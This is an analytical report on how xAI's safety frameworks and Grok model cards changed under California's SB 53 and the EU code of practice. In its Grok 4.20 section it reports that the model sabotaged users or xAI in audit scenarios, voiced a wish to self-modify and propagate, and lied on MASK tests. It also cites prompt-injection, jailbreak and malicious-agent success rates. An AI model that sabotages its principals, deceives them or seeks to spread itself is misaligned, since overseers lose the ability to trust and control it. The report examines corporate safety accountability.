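The law lets each company choose its own tests and thresholds. It covers only catastrophic risk, defined as the risk of a single incident that kills or seriously injures more than 50 people or causes over $1 billion in damage. The incident must involve a weapon of mass destruction, a serious crime or cyberattack by an unsupervised model, or a model that evades control. The law therefore doesn't cover most of the complaints about Grok's images and posts.

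Only California's Attorney General can sue, for up to $1 million per violation. That is a small sum for a business valued at more than a trillion dollars, though a public lawsuit would harm xAI more than the fine would.

### What xAI accepted in Europe

The EU published a code of practice for general-purpose AI in July 2025. Signing is voluntary but gives companies a recognised way to show they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code has three chapters, and xAI said on 31 July that it would sign only the one on safety and security, according to Reuters' *Musk's xAI to sign chapter on safety and security* (2025).

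The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies as full signatories, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. It lists xAI separately and says the company must show by "alternative adequate means" that it meets the EU AI Act's rules on transparency and copyright. Meta is not on the list.

The safety chapter applies only to developers of the most advanced models and commits them to assess and limit "systemic risks". They send their detailed reports to the Commission's AI Office rather than to the public. The underlying rules took effect on 2 August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them for another year, according to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025). The Commission can now demand information, inspect models and order recalls. The Act also allows fines of up to 3% of a company's worldwide turnover,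 which could be far more than California's fines.

### The frameworks of December 2025 and June 2026

xAI issued a new framework two days before SB 53 took effect and another six months later.

| Subject | August 2025 | December 2025 | June 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restricted biology and chemistry questions | The model must answer fewer than 1 in 20 | Same | No number |
| Lying on MASK | Under 1 in 2 | Same | No number, and no mention of MASK |
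| Named tests of dangerous knowledge and hacking | Four, counting WMDP as one | Same four | None |
| Scale of catastrophe | More than 100 deaths or $1 billion in damage | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion | No figure |
| Main risks | Malicious use and loss of control | Same | Weapons of mass destruction, hacking, loss of control and manipulation |
| Release decision | xAI will "balance various factors" | Same, after a review of test results | Only if xAI judges the risks acceptable |
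| Law or code cited | None | SB 53 | The EU code |

The December version is mostly the August text with additions that match items in SB 53. xAI adopted the law's definition of catastrophic risk, cited national and international standards, and added lines on protecting model weights, auditing compliance and reviewing risks from internal use. Careless editing left a footnote and a page number from the August document in the middle of a sentence about a biology benchmark.

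The two limits mattered more than they had in August, because from January California could seek a fine if xAI released a model that failed one, as Grok Code Fast 1 had. But xAI also kept the passage saying a release's benefits might outweigh a bad result, and that passage would have given it a defence.

In the same document, xAI disclosed some facts about its training data to comply with AB 2013, the law it is challenging in court. Most are very general. For example, it gave the size of its datasets as "trillions to tens of trillions of tokens". But it also gave the month it began training each model, which helps establish whether the February 2025 draft covered Grok 4.

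xAI had written the draft for models "not currently in development", and it now says that it began training Grok 4 around September 2024. On that dating, the draft did not cover Grok 4. The first model on the list that xAI began training after the draft is Grok 4.1, in about May 2025, and xAI had replaced the draft before releasing it. The draft therefore never applied to any model on the list. xAI gives September 2024 for Grok 3 too, so it may be counting work that the two models shared.

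xAI rewrote its framework much more thoroughly in June 2026. It took its list of four main risks from an analysis that followed the EU code, and promised a full assessment of its frontier models at least once a year. In December it had still relied on its basic refusal policy to address hacking, which it now treats as a core risk. It also widened its security goal to include state-sponsored attackers and insiders, whom AI Lab Watch had warned about in 2025.

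xAI now says it "will only proceed" if it determines that a model's risks are acceptable, and it calls its evaluations a precondition for public release. This is firmer than anything in the earlier versions. But xAI refers to thresholds and "risk tiers" without saying what they are, so outsiders can't tell when a model has exceeded one. AI Lab Watch caught the Grok Code Fast 1 violation because both the limit and the score were public, but a model with the same score would break no published rule today.

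xAI did not explain in the framework why it had dropped the limits, although SB 53 requires a published justification for a material change. It could have made a reasonable case. The 50% limit on lying was too generous to mean much, and an overall judgment can take account of evidence that a single score leaves out. The law may also have given xAI a reason to remove them, because a company that can be fined for breaking its framework is safer with vague promises than with exact ones.

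xAI also dropped the exemption for dangerous information that is "readily and easily available", which it had added three days after launching Grok 3. The idea has some legal support, since SB 53 excludes risks from information that is already public in substantially similar form.

### When the 2026 model cards came out

xAI dated its *Grok 4.20 System Card* (2026) 7 April, and wrote in it that people could already use the model through its apps. This suggests that the card came after the release, though xAI might have met its legal duty with a shorter report at the time.

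The Grok 4.20 card is one of xAI's more revealing ones. On AgentDojo, attackers who hid instructions in the material the model was working with succeeded 33% of the time, compared with 2% for Grok 4. The model also carried out 30% of the malicious tasks on AgentHarm, about double Grok 4's rate. xAI did not list Grok 4's scores alongside these two results. Where it did compare the models, Grok 4.20 usually scored better. For example, its dishonesty rate on a modified version of MASK was 27%, compared with 43% for Grok 4.

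xAI also ran an automated audit in which another AI put Grok 4.20 into situations designed to bring out bad behaviour. The model acted against its user's interests in 14% of the sabotage scenarios and against xAI's in 4%, both lower than for earlier models. When the testers asked what it would do without any duties or constraints, it expressed a wish to modify itself, become more intelligent and propagate. It is easy to read too much into such answers, because a model may just be repeating science fiction. But in its 2025 draft xAI had listed the spreading of similar AIs as a danger, and it deserves credit for publishing the result.

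There is less information on Grok 4.3, which came out in beta on 17 April according to Tech Jack Solutions' *What Is Grok 4.3?* (2026). Microsoft sells access to the model through its Azure cloud service. Its product page, *Grok 4.3*, refers customers to an xAI model card for details of the risks and reports that Microsoft ran its own safety evaluations.

xAI launched Grok 4.5 on 8 July, according to Axios' *Scoop* (2026), and dated SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.5 Model Card* (2026) 14 July. Park (2026), in *SpaceXAI Ships Grok 4.5 at $2/$6*, also reported that there was no card at launch, though the article appears to be AI-written and is weak evidence. A gap of six days is much better than the six weeks for Grok 4, but SB 53 does not allow one. Unless xAI published the required summaries elsewhere by 8 July, it seems to have broken the law.

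SpaceXAI published its model cards on time in Europe. Its *Public Summary of Training Content for Grok 4.5* (2026) gives 14 July as the date the company placed the model on the EU market, which is also the date of the model's card. Grok 4.6's card and EU release are both dated 12 August.

### The Grok 4.6 card

SpaceXAI's *Grok 4.6 Model Card* (2026) runs to about 40 pages. xAI wrote that the card's primary purpose was "to detail the capabilities of Grok 4.6 in quantitative and objective terms" in order to show where the model is most useful. The sections on capabilities such as coding, office work and engineering take up 21 pages, and the safety sections take up 11. These are the main safety results, as corrected on 17 August.

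| Test | Grok 4.5 | Grok 4.6 |
|---|---|---|
| Reproducing known software vulnerabilities (CyberGym) | 79.0% | 79.7% |
| Exploiting flaws in web applications (CVE-Bench) | 35.2% | 39.8% |
| Complying with harmful or dual-use hacking requests | 7.8% | 6.9% |
| Virology Capabilities Test | 65.5% | 67.4% |
| Refusing dangerous biology requests | 97.9% | 100% |
| Refusing dangerous chemistry requests | 96.7% | 100% |
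| Giving in to standard jailbreaks | 0.73% | 0.04% |
| Giving in to StrongREJECT, a public set of jailbreak tests | 1.5% | 3.9% |
| Giving in to long jailbreak conversations | Not reported | 1.0% |
| Answering harmful requests in general | 1.10% | 0.93% |
| Failing to respond safely to self-harm prompts | 0.50% | 0.84% |
| Lying on a revised version of MASK | 0.67% | 1.90% |

Most of these figures are good. In February 2025, 36 of Holistic AI's 37 jailbreaks worked on Grok 3. xAI ran the newer tests itself with different prompts, so the figures are not directly comparable, but a difference this large probably reflects much stronger safeguards. The StrongREJECT result is also low, even though it more than doubled from one model to the next. xAI reports that its rivals' models complied with 23% to 36% of the harmful or dual-use hacking requests, but it designed that test and does not publish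 the questions.

The 1.90% MASK score can't be compared with Grok 4.1's 49%, because xAI no longer counts an answer as a lie if the model is obviously playing a role. That change is sensible in some cases, since an actor is not lying, but MASK works largely by giving the model a role and a reason to deceive. The zoo assistant who promises woolly mammoths might now pass, depending on how xAI decides what is obvious. xAI once used MASK to decide on releases, but it had already downgraded the test in the Grok 4.5 card, calling the result "a release indicator rather than a pass/fail result".

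A bigger problem is that readers can't check the biology results against the company's thresholds. SpaceXAI wrote that Grok 4.6 "scores below the FAIF safety thresholds on dual-use knowledge", referring to its framework, and that the framework defines those thresholds, but the June framework contains no such numbers. Without its safeguards, the model scored 67.4% on the virology test, about three times the average for expert virologists and more than four times the example limit in xAI's 2025 draft. xAI may have an internal threshold above that score, and the model's refusal scores suggest that most users could not get at the knowledge.

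xAI also left out AgentDojo, AgentHarm and the sabotage audit, which had produced awkward results for Grok 4.20, although it sells Grok 4.6 mainly for coding and other work in which the model acts on its own. It also gave no results on manipulation, which it had named as one of its four main risks six weeks earlier.

The card includes tests of automated AI research, which the Future of Life Institute's panel had looked for and not found in xAI's earlier evaluations. xAI asked an early version of Grok 4.6 to speed up its own software. In five hours, the model tried 297 changes and submitted seven, and xAI put three of those into use. xAI presents this as an achievement and does not discuss whether AI that improves AI could become harder to control.

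xAI gave outside evaluators a version without restrictions and wrote that they had confirmed its findings on hacking. It did not name them, although it thanked 14 partners by name, mostly for running capability tests. It was more open about errors. It listed corrections to four sets of results at the front of the revised card, though without the old figures. A year earlier, it had removed a paragraph about the UK AI Security Institute from the Grok 4 card without any notice.

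### What a former engineer alleges

Better documents do not show that xAI gives safety more weight in its decisions. The main evidence on that is still the account of Devin Kim, the engineer suing xAI. He alleges that Jimmy Ba blocked safety work and fired him just before a planned presentation on it in September 2025. No trial has yet tested his claims.

If Kim is right about the dismissal, it came only weeks after xAI promised in its August framework to let staff report violations of it anonymously, "with protections from retaliation". The promise may not strictly have covered him, because a presentation about safety in general is not an anonymous report of a violation. But the dismissal would still be strong evidence that xAI's written policies had little influence on its managers.

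SB 53 would now make such a dismissal riskier for the company. It protects employees responsible for managing the most serious risks if they report a substantial danger or a violation of the law. Once an employee shows that the report contributed to the dismissal, the company must prove by "clear and convincing evidence" that it would have fired them anyway. These rules came too late to protect Kim. His account covers the period before Ba left in February 2026, so it provides little evidence of how xAI has made decisions since.

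### Why xAI's documents changed

European law fits the timing of xAI's first published safety results better than California's law does. xAI published its first complete framework and the Grok 4 card 20 days after saying it would sign the EU's safety chapter, and it noted in the card that the tested versions were available "including in the EU". However, the EU's rules did not yet apply to models already on the market, and nobody could enforce them. California's law can't explain why xAI began publishing results, because the Grok 4 card came out 40 days before Newsom signed SB 53. xAI published three more cards before that law took effect.

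Researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic also publicly criticized the release of Grok 4 in July 2025, so criticism may have mattered just as much as the approaching regulation. Earlier criticism had achieved little, and xAI published nothing in response to the complaints about Grok 3 in February or the missed deadline in May. Louder criticism and approaching regulation together are a better explanation than either alone.

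The law is clearly the main reason for the later frameworks, which first follow California's list of topics and then the EU's vocabulary. It explains the contents of the model cards less well, because xAI reports results on self-harm, child safety and sycophancy, which SB 53 does not require.

Customers probably explain much of this. xAI now offers its models through Microsoft's office software and the data companies Snowflake and Databricks, whose clients want to know how a model behaves before they build on it. This would also explain why the cards read partly like sales brochures. xAI advertises "non-intrusive safeguards", and a later version of the Grok 4.5 card adds a section on the model's engineering skills. In a post about biology, SpaceXAI wrote that it considered the risk of refusing helpful work "equally serious as the risk of aiding malicious use". Many scientists would sympathise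 with that view, but a company that wanted their business would also have a commercial reason to express it.

xAI's growth is a weaker explanation, because the company already had billions of dollars when it launched Grok 3 and had been publishing cards for months before it became part of a listed company in 2026. More staff and a larger business may have made the cards longer and more polished, but they don't explain the timing of the first one.

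xAI's later publication of safety cards is evidence against competition as the main cause of the earlier omissions. It published four cards between August and November 2025, while it was still trying to overtake OpenAI and before anyone could fine it for not publishing. It could probably have published one for Grok 3 if its leaders had wanted to. This supports the view that the omissions reflected xAI's own priorities. But those priorities must have been able to change under pressure, because a company with no interest in safety would not have published Grok 4.20's poor results on hijacking.

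The new documents also suggest that xAI still does less where it has more discretion. It had to publish a framework, but California let it choose how precise to be, and it removed the only numbers in the framework. Its larger rivals have also weakened their frameworks, so the timing of the Grok 4.5 card is stronger evidence about xAI in particular. xAI had the card ready for the European release, where a violation could cost it a share of its worldwide turnover, but apparently not for the American launch six days earlier, where the maximum fine was $1 million.
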